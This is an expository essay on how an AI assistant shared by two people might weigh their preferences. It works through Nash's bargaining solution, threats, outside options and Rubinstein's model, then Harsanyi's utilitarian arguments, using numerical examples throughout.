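# Nash Bargaining Weights and Harsanyi's Equal Weights: How an AI Should Combine the Preferences of Several People

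## The problem of serving two people with one decision

Ann and Ben share one AI assistant. It books their travel, plans their meals, spends a joint budget and decides whose errand to run when there is time for only one. They want different things, but the assistant has to follow a single policy, which is a plan for what to do in every situation it may meet. Every policy serves each of them to some degree, so the assistant needs a rule for how much each person counts.

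Economists and philosophers studied such rules long before anyone could build them into a machine. The mathematician John Nash and the economist John Harsanyi gave the two best-known answers in the 1950s, and their answers differ. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies the question to AI. In that paper, the principals are those being served, who may be individuals, companies or states, and the agent is whatever acts for them, which may be a robot, a corporation or a web-based AI system. Nash and Harsanyi both start from numbers that measure how well a policy serves each principal, and much of the later difficulty comes from what those numbers leave out.

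### Putting numbers on what somebody wants

An assistant needs to know more than how a person ranks outcomes. Suppose Ann prefers a holiday in the mountains to one in a city, and a city to a beach. The assistant can't tell from this ranking whether to give up a guaranteed city trip for a booking that will probably be in the mountains but might be on the beach. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than a ranking, and John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published it in a 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern.

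Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to show how to construct a utility function. Suppose somebody likes bananas most, coconuts least, and strawberries somewhere in between. The banana gets a utility of 1 and the coconut gets 0. To place the strawberry, we compare getting it for certain with a gamble that yields either the banana or the coconut. The strawberry's utility is the probability of the banana at which the person finds the two equally good. That utility is 0.5 if it takes a 50 per cent chance of the banana, and close to 0 if a slim chance is enough. The full list of such numbers is the person's utility function.

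The method works for anyone whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions:

- The person can compare any two gambles (completeness).
- The comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity).
- Mixing the same third prospect into both gambles, with the same probability, leaves the preference between them as it was (independence).
- No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it overrides everything else (continuity).

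Under these conditions, the utility of a gamble equals its expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the strawberry has utility 0.5 and an apple has utility 0.3. This person values a coin toss between them as much as a coin toss between a 50 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of a banana, which amounts to a 40 per cent chance of a banana overall. So the coin toss between the strawberry and the apple has utility 0.4.

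The 0 and the 1 at the ends of the scale were free choices, though. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, states the point exactly: if u is a utility function for somebody, then so is au + b, for any positive a and any b. The expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so whichever gamble came out ahead before still comes out ahead. Temperature works the same way, since a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit moves the zero and changes the size of a degree without making any day warmer than another. (A negative a would turn the whole ranking upside down.)

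The freedom to rescale a person's utilities is harmless when a decision serves only that person, but it matters a great deal when the decision serves two. If Ann's and Ben's scales both top out at 10, nothing in their choices among gambles shows that the two tens are equally good to have. Ben's numbers would describe his preferences just as well if they were all multiplied by seven. Judging whether a gain to Ann is larger or smaller than a gain to Ben, which is called an interpersonal comparison, therefore requires further information or a further convention.

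### What the assistant can offer

With a utility function for each of them, every policy becomes a pair of expected utilities (a, b), the first number for Ann and the second for Ben. In the example that runs through all that follows, the available pairs are those with a and b at least 0 and

a² + b² ≤ 100.

On a graph, this is a quarter of a disc with radius 10. The assistant can reach (10, 0) by devoting itself to Ann or (0, 10) by devoting itself to Ben, and neither person can get more than 10. The example also assumes that Ann and Ben agree on how likely each policy is to have each result.

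The set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two available pairs stays inside it. Nash justified this with lotteries, because two people who can agree on either of two plans can also agree to toss a coin between them. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who cannot agree on the park or the movies for Sunday and let a coin, or the weather, decide. Critch and Russell also let their agent choose one policy at random at the outset and follow it to the end.

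Allowing lotteries can make both people better off. Suppose the assistant had only three policies, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and could not randomise. Then (4, 4) would be a reasonable compromise, since switching to either of the others would hurt somebody. If the assistant could toss a coin between the two extreme policies, each person would get an expected value of 5, which is better for both. In the quarter disc, (7, 7) is also available, since 7² + 7² = 98 is within the limit of 100, and it is better for both than the coin toss.

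An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative makes one person better off without making another worse off. The pair (5, 5) is not Pareto optimal, but (8, 6), (6, 8) and (10, 0) are. The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto optimal outcomes, which in the example is the curved edge where a² + b² = 100. Few people object to keeping the assistant on the frontier, since anywhere else one person could get more without the other getting less. But the frontier includes everything from (10, 0), where Ben gets nothing, to (0, 10), where Ann gets nothing.

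The two people may also fail to agree on any policy. Perhaps they would then cancel the subscription and each do without. The utilities they would get in that case are the disagreement point. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls it the status quo. That name fits many cases, though a breakdown can also leave people worse off than they are now. Kıbrıs stresses that any one party can bring about disagreement alone, whereas an agreement needs everybody's consent.

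In the basic example the disagreement point is (0, 0). If Ben already had a decent assistant of his own, it might be (0, 5). He would refuse any policy worth less than 5 to him, so the acceptable part of the frontier would shrink to the stretch between (0, 10) and roughly (8.7, 5), which still leaves a wide range of policies to choose from.

Nash sets the disagreement point at the zero of each person's utility scale for convenience, so the two are easy to confuse. The choice of zero is arbitrary. Adding 3 to all of Ann's utilities moves the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and the outcome (8, 6) to (11, 6), but her gain from the agreement is still 8. Getting his own assistant, however, would change how much Ben loses if they fail to agree.

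### Reading weights off the frontier

An obvious way to choose a point on the frontier is to assign weights to Ann's and Ben's utilities and pick the point with the largest weighted sum. Conversely, whichever point on the frontier the assistant chooses, some pair of weights gives it the largest weighted sum.

Take any point (p, q) on the frontier, so that p² + q² = 100, and compare it with any available pair (a, b). A sum of squares is never negative, so

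(a − p)² + (b − q)² ≥ 0.

Multiplying out gives 2(pa + qb) ≤ a² + b² + p² + q², and the right-hand side is at most 200. So pa + qb is at most 100, and it equals 100 only when (a, b) = (p, q). Therefore (p, q) has the largest weighted sum when Ann's weight is p and Ben's is q.

At (8, 6) the weights are 8 and 6, or 4 to 3, since only the ratio matters. These are the implied weights of (8, 6). The weighted sum 4a + 3b is 50 at (8, 6), 48 at (6, 8), 40 at (10, 0) and about 49.5 at the even-handed point (7.07, 7.07). You can read the implied weights as an exchange rate. Near (8, 6), Ben can gain about 4 small units of utility for every 3 that Ann gives up, so someone who thinks (8, 6) is exactly right must regard Ben's gain and Ann's loss as an even trade.

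The result also holds for shapes other than the quarter disc. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard version: if the set of available utilities is closed and convex, every Pareto optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum with no negative weights. The paper then shows that an outcome can maximise such a sum without being Pareto optimal. If the assistant could never raise Ann's utility above 8, for example, the available set would have a straight vertical edge from (8, 0) to (8, 6). With all the weight on Ann, every point on that edge would tie for the maximum, including (8, 0), which denies Ben 6 units without benefiting anyone. The paper's solution is to maximise in rounds. Each round chooses among the outcomes that tied in the previous one, and the last round must give everyone a positive weight. An outcome is Pareto optimal if and only if some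 such sequence of weights leads to it.

Critch and Russell prove a similar result for policies. They state that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum with nonnegative weights. The capped example shows that this equivalence is slightly too strong when one of the weights is zero. This matters little for Ann and Ben, because few people would propose an assistant that ignores one of them. In the same example, the corner (8, 6) does not imply a single ratio of weights, because it maximises the weighted sum whenever the ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's is at least 4 to 3.

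So a demand for unanimity, meaning that the assistant should never pass up a policy both people would accept as an improvement, does not determine the weights. On the quarter disc, every ratio of weights from zero to infinity corresponds to some point on the frontier. The existence of implied weights also does not prove that the assistant ought to think in weighted sums. As *Total utilitarianism is fine* observes, the geometry shows that maximising such a sum can reach a Pareto optimal outcome, but a further argument is needed to show that the outcome must be reached that way. Ann and Ben could have arrived at (8, 6) by haggling or by drawing straws between policies, and the implied weights would still be 4 to 3.

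### Three numbers that go by the name of weight

Writers on this subject use "weight" for at least three different quantities, and some disagreements turn out to be about which one is meant.

A multiplier is a number that somebody writes into the sum in advance. If a designer decides on 4 for Ann and 3 for Ben, the assistant chooses the policy worth 8 to Ann and 6 to Ben. But multipliers, even equal ones, mean nothing until somebody has fixed the scales for Ann's and Ben's utilities. If we double all of Ben's numbers, which changes nothing about Ben, and leave the multipliers at 4 and 3, the assistant switches to a policy that on the old scales is worth about 5.5 to Ann and 8.3 to Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that weights can also be absorbed into the units. If we multiply Ann's utilities by 4 and Ben's by 3, a plain unweighted sum gives the same ranking of policies as the original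 weighted one.

The implied weight is the ratio anyone can work out from the frontier once a policy has been chosen, by whatever method. It also depends on the units. Doubling Ben's numbers moves the policy at (8, 6) to (8, 12), and its implied weights become 8 to 3 instead of 4 to 3.

The weighted version of Nash's rule that Kıbrıs describes raises each person's gain over the disagreement point to a power, multiplies the results, and picks the outcome with the largest product. These powers, the bargaining exponents, add up to 1, and Kıbrıs interprets them as bargaining power. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the exponents that lead to (8, 6) are 0.64 for Ann and 0.36 for Ben, a ratio of 16 to 9. Each exponent is proportional to the person's implied weight times their gain, which is 4 × 8 for Ann and 3 × 6 for Ben. Doubling Ben's numbers doesn't change the exponents, because his gain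 doubles while his implied weight halves relative to Ann's.

The same policy for Ann and Ben thus has implied weights of 4 to 3 and exponents of 16 to 9, so a remark that Ann "counts for more" could refer to either ratio. Equal exponents also don't guarantee equal implied weights.

Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the principals' gains over the disagreement point, with equal exponents. What each principal could get without an agreement therefore affects what each gets with one. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi argued for adding up utilities on a common scale and counting everybody equally, reasoning that an impartial judge favours nobody.

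In the basic example, both proposals lead to (7.07, 7.07) if Ann's and Ben's scales are comparable as they stand and neither person has anything to fall back on. If Ben has an assistant of his own, Nash's outcome moves in his favour, while Harsanyi's stays the same. Both outcomes lie on the frontier, so efficiency is no basis for choosing between them. The dispute is over whether Ben's ability to walk away is a proper reason to set the weights so that the shared assistant does more for him.

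## 1950 to 1986: Nash's bargaining solution and where power enters it

Before 1950, most economists thought the terms of a deal between two people depended on "bargaining ability", which nobody had defined. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) recounts that even von Neumann and Morgenstern left the outcome to psychological traits outside their model. *Bargaining and Markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) traces the formal theory of bargaining to Nash's work in the early 1950s.

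Nash removed psychology from the bargaining problem by idealising the bargainers. His two bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed of each other's tastes. Neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The problem then consists only of the utility pairs they could reach together and the pair they would get without cooperating. Nash asked how much the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each of them. His examples included an employer facing a union and two nations trading with each other.

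Nash's solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains. Suppose Ann has a cheaper assistant that gives her 3.5 if she and Ben fail to agree, while Ben would get nothing, so the disagreement point is (3.5, 0). At (8, 6) Ann gains 4.5 and Ben gains 6, and the product is 27. The product is about 25 at (7.07, 7.07) and about 24 at (9, 4.36), and no policy in the quarter disc gives more than 27. Nash derived this rule from conditions that he thought any reasonable solution should meet.

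### Four axioms and the proof

The conditions, now known as Nash's axioms, are these:

- No available outcome is better for both people than the chosen one (efficiency).
- A change in the zero or the unit of somebody's utility scale makes no difference to the policy they agree on (scale invariance).
- If swapping the two people's gains in any available pair always gives another available pair, both people gain equally (symmetry).
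- If two people would settle on an outcome from a long list of options, they would also settle on it from a shorter list that still contains it (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Nash built scale invariance into his set-up instead of listing it as an assumption. He took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. He defended independence by arguing that two people who would agree on a certain deal anyway should be willing to promise in advance to rule out some of the other deals.

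To show that these axioms allow only one outcome, Nash began with the point where the product is largest, which is (8, 6) in the example. Scale invariance lets us measure Ann's gains in units of 4.5 and Ben's in units of 6, so that point becomes (1, 1).

On the new scales, no available pair of gains adds up to more than 2. Suppose there were such a pair, (x, y). The assistant could then run a lottery that gives (x, y) with a small probability t and (1, 1) otherwise. The product of the expected gains would be

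1 + t(x + y − 2) + t²(x − 1)(y − 1).

For a small enough t, the last term is too small to matter and the product is above 1. But (1, 1) was supposed to have the largest product, so no such pair exists. (On these particular scales, then, Nash's outcome also maximises the plain sum.)

All the available pairs fit inside a large square that has one side along the line x + y = 2 and is symmetric across the diagonal x = y. If every pair in the square were available, symmetry would require equal gains, and efficiency would rule out every equal pair except (1, 1). Ann and Ben's real options are only part of the square, but they include (1, 1), so independence requires that it be chosen from them too. In the old units, this is (8, 6).

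### Bill, Jack and the ball

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who together own nine goods and have no money. He assumed that the utility of several goods is the sum of their separate utilities.

| Item | Owner before | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack | Owner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | Jack |
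| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | Jack |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | Bill |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | Bill |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | Jack |

Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and receives goods worth 20, so he gains 12. Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him and receives goods worth 9, so he gains 5. The product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would be 56. If Jack kept the knife instead, the gains would be 6 and 7, and the product would be 42.

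Jack gets the ball, although Bill's number for it is 2 and Jack's is only 1. Nash says the two utility functions are arbitrary, so comparing those numbers means nothing. The deal makes sense if we multiply all of Jack's numbers by 2.4, which is Bill's gain divided by Jack's. The ball's weighted value is then 2.4 for Jack and 2 for Bill, while the knife's is 4.8 for Jack and 6 for Bill. Each of the nine items ends up with the person for whom its weighted value is higher.

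If the numbers in the table were dollar values and the two could pay each other, Bill would keep the ball. Nash's solution would have them make the trades with the largest total gain, 18 dollars, and split it equally through a payment. For instance, Bill could swap the book, the whip and the bat for the pen, the toy and the knife, which would leave him 14 dollars better off and Jack 4. Bill would then pay Jack 5 dollars, so that each gained 9.

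### Do the options nobody picks matter?

The last step of the proof uses independence of irrelevant alternatives to apply the solution for an imaginary square to the options people really have. Critics have found this axiom the hardest to accept.

In the basic case, where the disagreement point is (0, 0), Nash's outcome stays at (7.07, 7.07) if the provider withdraws every policy worth more than 8 to Ann. It would stay there even if the limit fell to 7.1. Ann would then get nearly her maximum, while Ben would get about 3 less than his. Ben could fairly ask why Ann's worse prospects don't change the outcome.

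Better options can even hurt the person they favour. Suppose the assistant has three policies, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7.5, 7.5) to Ann and Ben, along with lotteries between them. Nash's outcome is (7.5, 7.5). Now the provider replaces the compromise with a policy worth (10, 7). For any utility Ann gets, the assistant can now give Ben at least as much as before, and usually more. If Ann gets 7.5, for example, Ben can get 7.75. But Nash's outcome moves to (10, 7), so Ben loses half a unit.

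Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. They replaced independence with monotonicity, which requires that Ben not end up with less if the most he can get rises at every level of Ann's utility. Their solution gives both people the same fraction of the largest gain each could have had. With the three policies above, that fraction is 75 per cent before the change and about 77 per cent after it, so Ben no longer loses. When the provider limits Ann to 8 in the quarter disc, the solution moves to about (6.2, 7.8), which gives each person 78 per cent of the most they could get.

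A drawback is that policies nobody would choose affect the result. Ben gains when Ann's favourite policies become unavailable, even though the two were never going to adopt them, so he has a reason to get them removed. It is also harder to find a natural negotiation that ends at this solution. Binmore and colleagues describe a procedure by Hervé Moulin in which the two people bid for the right to make the first proposal, but they doubt that such an auction counts as bargaining in the usual sense.

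### What a fallback does to the weights

In the barter, Jack's weight was 2.4 times Bill's because Bill's gain was 2.4 times Jack's. Weights are inversely proportional to gains in any outcome that maximises a Nash product.

Write g and h for Ann's and Ben's gains over the disagreement point, and α and β for their bargaining exponents. The weighted Nash outcome maximises g^α × h^β. It therefore also maximises the logarithm of that product, α log g + β log h. If the assistant gives Ann a tiny extra amount e, the logarithm rises by αe/g. If it takes a tiny amount f from Ben, the logarithm falls by βf/h. At the best point on a smooth frontier, a tiny move along the frontier must leave these two changes in balance. A weighted sum with weight α/g on Ann and β/h on Ben balances at exactly the same point, and since the set is convex, that point is its maximum. So

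implied weight = bargaining exponent ÷ gain over the disagreement point.

With equal exponents, the implied weights are inversely proportional to the gains from the agreement, so the person who gains less has the larger weight. On the quarter disc, the implied weights at (a, b) are in the ratio a to b, so Nash's outcome is the frontier point where a times Ann's gain equals b times Ben's gain. At (8, 6) with the disagreement point at (3.5, 0), both products are 36. The table shows the results of this condition for several disagreement points.

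| Disagreement point | Nash's outcome | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Implied weights, Ann to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (7.07, 7.07) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 1 to 1 |
| (3.5, 0) | (8, 6) | 4.5 | 6 | 4 to 3 |
| (8, 0) | (9.35, 3.55) | 1.35 | 3.55 | 2.6 to 1 |
| (0, 5) | (5.4, 8.4) | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1 to 1.6 |

As Ann's fallback improves, she gets more from the shared assistant, even though her needs haven't changed and sharing adds less to what she would have had anyway. When she would have 8 without Ben, the agreement adds only 1.35 for her, and the assistant acts as if a unit for Ann were worth 2.6 units for Ben. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also depends on fallbacks. With the disagreement point at (3.5, 0), it gives about (7.8, 6.2), close to Nash's (8, 6).

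Doubling Ann's utility scale changes none of these policies, because her gain doubles while her implied weight halves relative to Ben's.

### Threats

So far the disagreement point has been a fact about the situation. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the bargainers choose it. Each person first announces what they will do if the talks fail, and together these threats fix the disagreement point. The two then bargain from that point, and Nash assumed they could enforce any agreement they reached.

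Suppose Ann's cheaper assistant, the one worth 3.5 to her, needs access to accounts that she shares with Ben. Ben could threaten to lock them, which would leave Ann at 0 and Ben, who would also be inconvenienced, at −2. With the disagreement point at (0, −2), Nash's outcome is about (7.5, 6.6), compared with (8, 6) when Ben makes no threat. Ben therefore gains from making the threat, even though carrying it out would hurt him.

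We can use the implied weights to check whether a threat is worth making. At (8, 6) they are 4 to 3, so a threat improves Ben's position if 4 times the harm to Ann is more than 3 times the harm to himself. Here these products are 14 and 6, so the threat helps him. Ann can test her own threats the same way. Since both people expect to end up on the frontier, a threat that improves one person's position worsens the other's, and the choice of threats is a strictly competitive game. Nash proved that this game has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium leads to the same agreement.

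The theory requires threats to be binding. Once talks have failed, locking the accounts would leave Ben worse off by 2 and bring him nothing, so Ann would ignore the threat unless he had somehow committed himself to carrying it out. Binmore and colleagues share the doubts of the economist Thomas Schelling, who gave many examples of how hard it is to make such commitments in real life. Whether a threat that works should count in a fair decision is a separate question.

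Nash also wanted to derive his solution by modelling the negotiation itself. In his demand game, Ann and Ben simultaneously name the utility they each insist on. If the assistant can provide both, they get what they demanded. Otherwise they get their disagreement utilities. Every efficient division that gives both of them more than their disagreement utilities is an equilibrium. If Ben demands 6, for example, Ann can do no better than demand 8. Nash then made both of them slightly unsure where the frontier lies, so that demanding more raises the risk of getting only the disagreement utilities. As this uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria with a chance of agreement converge on the outcome with the largest product.

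Harsanyi, who counted everyone equally in his ethics, gave another defence of Nash's product as an account of bargaining, building on a 1930 model by the economist Frederik Zeuthen. When two demands clash, the person whose proposal has the smaller product of gains backs down. Suppose Ann proposes (9, 4.36), Ben proposes (7.07, 7.07), and both get zero if they don't agree. The products are about 39 and 50, so Ann concedes. Harsanyi therefore accepted Nash's product as a description of how rational people bargain, but he recommended a different rule to an impartial judge.

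### Headcount and uncertainty as exponents

Without the symmetry axiom, the exponents can differ. For example, exponents of 0.64 and 0.36 lead to (8, 6) when neither Ann nor Ben has a fallback. Several writers looked for something these exponents could measure.

*Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) derives unequal exponents from a larger bargain in which everyone has equal exponents. Suppose Ann speaks for 16 people who all want what she wants, and Ben speaks for 9 who all want what he wants. With 25 equal bargainers, Nash's product contains Ann's gain 16 times and Ben's gain 9 times. The outcome that maximizes it also maximizes the product of the two gains with exponents of 16/25 (0.64) for Ann and 9/25 (0.36) for Ben.

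Setting the exponents by headcount protects the smaller group more than weighting a sum by headcount does. At (8, 6), the groups' implied weights are 4 to 3, even though their sizes are 16 to 9. Each member of Ben's group has a third more weight than each member of Ann's, because each gains 6 where a member of Ann's group gains 8. Adding up all 25 people's utilities without rescaling them would weight the groups 16 to 9 and lead to about (8.7, 4.9).

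In 1972 Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten had instead used exponents to represent what the bargainers don't know about each other. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 64 per cent chance that Ann prefers mountain holidays and a 36 per cent chance that she prefers the beach. Harsanyi and Selten's product then has one factor for Ann if she prefers mountains, with an exponent of 0.64, and another for Ann if she prefers the beach, with an exponent of 0.36. Ben's factor has an exponent of 1 if Ann is sure what he wants. The exponents in this theory are probabilities, and they don't measure how strong a bargainer is or how many people are on each side.

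### Patience as an exponent

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, time is the source of bargaining power. Two people take turns proposing how to divide a dollar. If one refuses an offer, that person makes the next one after a delay, and this can go on indefinitely. Both prefer to get their money sooner. Rubinstein considered only equilibria in which each person would have reason to follow their strategy at every stage, which excludes empty threats, such as a threat to hold out for 90 cents. Under fairly mild conditions, exactly one such equilibrium exists, and in it the two agree at once.

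Suppose Ann discounts the future at 9 per cent a year and Ben at 16 per cent, compounded continuously, and a year passes between offers. If Ann goes first, she keeps about 67 cents and offers Ben 33. Ben accepts because the 39 cents he could keep on his own turn, a year later, is worth only 33 to him now. If Ben goes first, Ann gets about 61 cents. As the delay between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and Ann's share approaches 64 cents.

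The exponents are inversely proportional to the discount rates, so discount rates in the ratio 9 to 16 give the exponents 0.64 and 0.36. On the quarter disc, these exponents lead to (8, 6) if an endless dispute is worth nothing to either person. The exponents that represented 16 people against 9 can also represent one patient person against one impatient person.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared impatience with another reason to settle, the risk that talks break down. Suppose that after each refusal, talks end with probability p. When Ann proposes, she leaves Ben only 1 − p times what he would gain from his own proposal, and Ben does the same to her when he proposes. Going from Ann's proposal to Ben's therefore multiplies her gain by 1 − p and divides his by 1 − p, so the product of their gains stays the same. As p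 gets smaller, the two proposals converge along the frontier on the point where this product is largest. If neither has anything to fall back on and the risk is 10 per cent, the proposer gets about 7.4 on the quarter disc and the other person 6.7. At 1 per cent, they get 7.11 and 7.04.

Both people face the same risk, so their exponents are equal, and the disagreement point is whatever a breakdown would leave them with. If they are also impatient, each person's exponent is proportional to 1 divided by the sum of the yearly breakdown risk and that person's discount rate. Suppose talks between Ann and Ben break down at a rate of 20 per cent a year and a breakdown leaves both at 0. Ann's exponent falls from 0.64 to about 0.55, because patience helps her less when the talks may break down. The outcome is about (7.4, 6.7).

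Binmore and colleagues warn against reading too much into these exponents. If we know only how a person trades off money against delay, we can describe them with a different discount rate by changing their utility function to match. For example, raising Ann's discounted utility to the power 16/9 turns her rate of 9 per cent into 16 per cent without changing any of her choices about money and time. The two exponents become equal, but the predicted deal doesn't change. So we can say that Ann's exponent is 0.64 only after something else, such as her choices among gambles, has fixed her utility function.

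The model's result also depends heavily on its assumptions. If each delay costs a fixed fee instead of a percentage, Ann takes the whole dollar when she makes the first offer and has the lower fee. If three people take turns proposing and all must agree, any division can be an equilibrium when each person values a dollar next round at fifty cents or more today. Rubinstein's result as it stands therefore cannot justify exponents for three principals.

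### An option to leave

These models of negotiation also raise the question of which fallbacks in the table belong in the disagreement point. Talks can fail because an accident ends them, because they drag on forever, or because someone leaves for a better offer. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein argue that the disagreement point should include only what people would get in the first two cases. In wage talks during a strike, for example, the disagreement point is what each side receives while the strike lasts. A job the workers could take elsewhere is an outside option, and it should affect the agreement only if it is better than what they would get by staying.

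This makes a large difference for Ann. Suppose neither she nor Ben gets anything while they argue, and she can leave at any time for an assistant worth 3.5 to her. The bargain already gives her 7.07, so Ben knows she won't leave, and the outcome stays at (7.07, 7.07). If the other assistant is worth 8 to her, Ben has to match it to keep her, but he has no reason to offer more. The outcome is then (8, 6), so Ann gets 8 instead of the 9.35 she would get if 8 were her disagreement utility.

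The policy at (8, 6) could therefore result from Ann's exit option worth 8, her disagreement payoff of 3.5, her patience, or the 16 people behind her. The implied weights are 4 to 3 in every case, so an observer who knew only the policy couldn't tell which kind of power had produced it.

Economists had often used outside options as disagreement points, which Binmore, Shaked and Sutton called naive in *An outside option experiment* (1989). In their experiment, the prediction that an outside option is irrelevant unless somebody would take it performed well against the conventional method. This prediction assumes that people can leave only after refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to keep them. If people can leave as soon as the other side refuses their offer, for example by hanging up the telephone, there can be several equilibria, and in some of them a threat to leave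 is credible. Harsanyi and Selten analysed a somewhat different bargaining model in 1988 and reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein found this worrying and called for more research.

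## 1953 to 1955: Harsanyi's two arguments for adding utilities

Nash's bargainers each pursue their own interests. In 1953, Harsanyi asked instead which policy someone would choose for Ann and Ben without knowing which of the two they would become. In 1955, he gave a second argument, which needs no imaginary chooser. Both arguments lead to adding utilities.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had remarked that utilities derived from gambles might be useful for studying risk but could not play their traditional role in welfare economics. Harsanyi (1953) disagreed in a two-page paper, *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*.

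Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate his idea with incomes. They imagine a poor person who recommends a distribution that heavily favours the poor. Nobody can tell whether this person is being fair or self-interested. If the same advice came from someone who didn't know their own income, or anything else about themselves that might sway them, there would be no reason to suspect self-interest.

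Suppose an outsider, Clara, must choose the shared assistant's policy and will then take the place of either Ann or Ben, with equal probability. The policy worth (8, 6) gives her an even chance of 8 or 6, so her expected utility is 7. A policy devoted entirely to Ann gives her an even chance of 10 or 0, so her expected utility is 5. She does best with (7.07, 7.07). If Clara follows expected utility theory, she ranks every policy by the average of Ann's and Ben's utilities. With a fixed number of people, the average and the sum give the same ranking.

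When Clara imagines being in Ann's place, she takes on Ann's tastes as well as her circumstances. If Clara hates heights and Ann loves them, Clara must value a mountain holiday in Ann's place as Ann does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this the Principle of Acceptance. It makes Clara's preferences among gambles in Ann's place identical to Ann's, so her utilities there can differ from Ann's only in their zero and their unit. A different zero adds the same amount to every policy and so doesn't affect the result, but a different unit does. Suppose Clara thinks that going from Ann's worst policy to Ann's best is twice as large a gain as going from Ben's worst to Ben's best. She then maximises 2a + b and picks (8.94, 4.47), although she is still equally likely to be either of them. Averaging the original numbers assumed that a 10 in Ann's place is as good as a 10 in Ben's.

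Clara's task in this argument is also probably impossible. Mongin and Pivato point out that Alice might imagine some of what Cleopatra or Shakespeare cared about, but presumably not all of it. And a person who has set aside all her own preferences is perhaps no longer anyone in particular, so it is unclear whose judgement the result is. Imagining the lives of two people who share an assistant is easier, but Clara still has to choose the units using only her imagination.

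### The aggregation theorem

The 1955 argument is about a group ranking, which could be the assistant's own ranking of lotteries over policies. As Mongin and Pivato state it, the aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over the lotteries satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity).
- The group ranking satisfies the same conditions.
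- The group ranking respects unanimity. If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too. If somebody prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, the group shares that preference.

Choose any utility functions U₁ to Uₙ that represent the n people's preferences over gambles in the usual expected-utility way, and any such function W for the group. Then there are positive weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant c such that, for every lottery p,

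W(p) = w₁U₁(p) + … + wₙUₙ(p) + c.

Harsanyi's original version assumed unanimity only for indifference, meaning that if everyone is indifferent between two options, the group must be too. This allows negative weights, and Harsanyi noted that excluding them would take one more postulate.

Every Pareto optimal outcome on the frontier has implied weights, but those weights could change whenever the available policies change. Harsanyi's theorem is stronger because its premises require a single set of weights that ranks all the lotteries.

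To see why, we can draw the group's utility for each pair (a, b) as a height above the quarter disc. Each pair has only one height, because both people are indifferent between two lotteries with the same pair, so the group must be indifferent too. A coin toss between any two pairs gives Ann and Ben expected utilities midway between those pairs. This midpoint is in the quarter disc because the disc is convex, and its height is midway between the two original heights because the group follows expected utility theory. The same reasoning works for every other probability, so the height changes at a constant rate along any straight line. The surface is therefore a plane, with height w₁a + w₂b + c. The group must prefer (6, 0) to (5, 0) and (0, 6) to (0, 5), so both weights are positive.

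Suppose the group assigns 0 to (0, 0), 40 to (10, 0) and 30 to (0, 10). These values determine the value it must assign to (7, 7). A coin toss between (7, 7) and (0, 0) gives each person an expected utility of 3.5. So does a lottery with a 35 per cent chance of (10, 0), a 35 per cent chance of (0, 10) and a 30 per cent chance of (0, 0). The group values that lottery at 14 + 10.5 = 24.5, so it must value the coin toss at 24.5 too. This makes (7, 7) worth 49, which is 4 × 7 + 3 × 7.

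A group that ranked lotteries by Nash's product would not pass this test. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the product is 0 at both (10, 0) and (0, 10), but a coin toss between them gives each person an expected utility of 5 and has a product of 25. The group would therefore prefer the coin toss to either outcome, even though it is indifferent between the two. Such a group respects unanimity as long as both people gain something. When Ben gains nothing, the product is always 0, so the group is indifferent between (6, 0) and (5, 0) although Ann is not. Because the group breaks the second premise, a defender of Nash has to deny that a group's decisions should look like those of one rational person. A defender can plausibly deny this, since Ann and Ben can strike a bargain without forming a joint preference about everything else.

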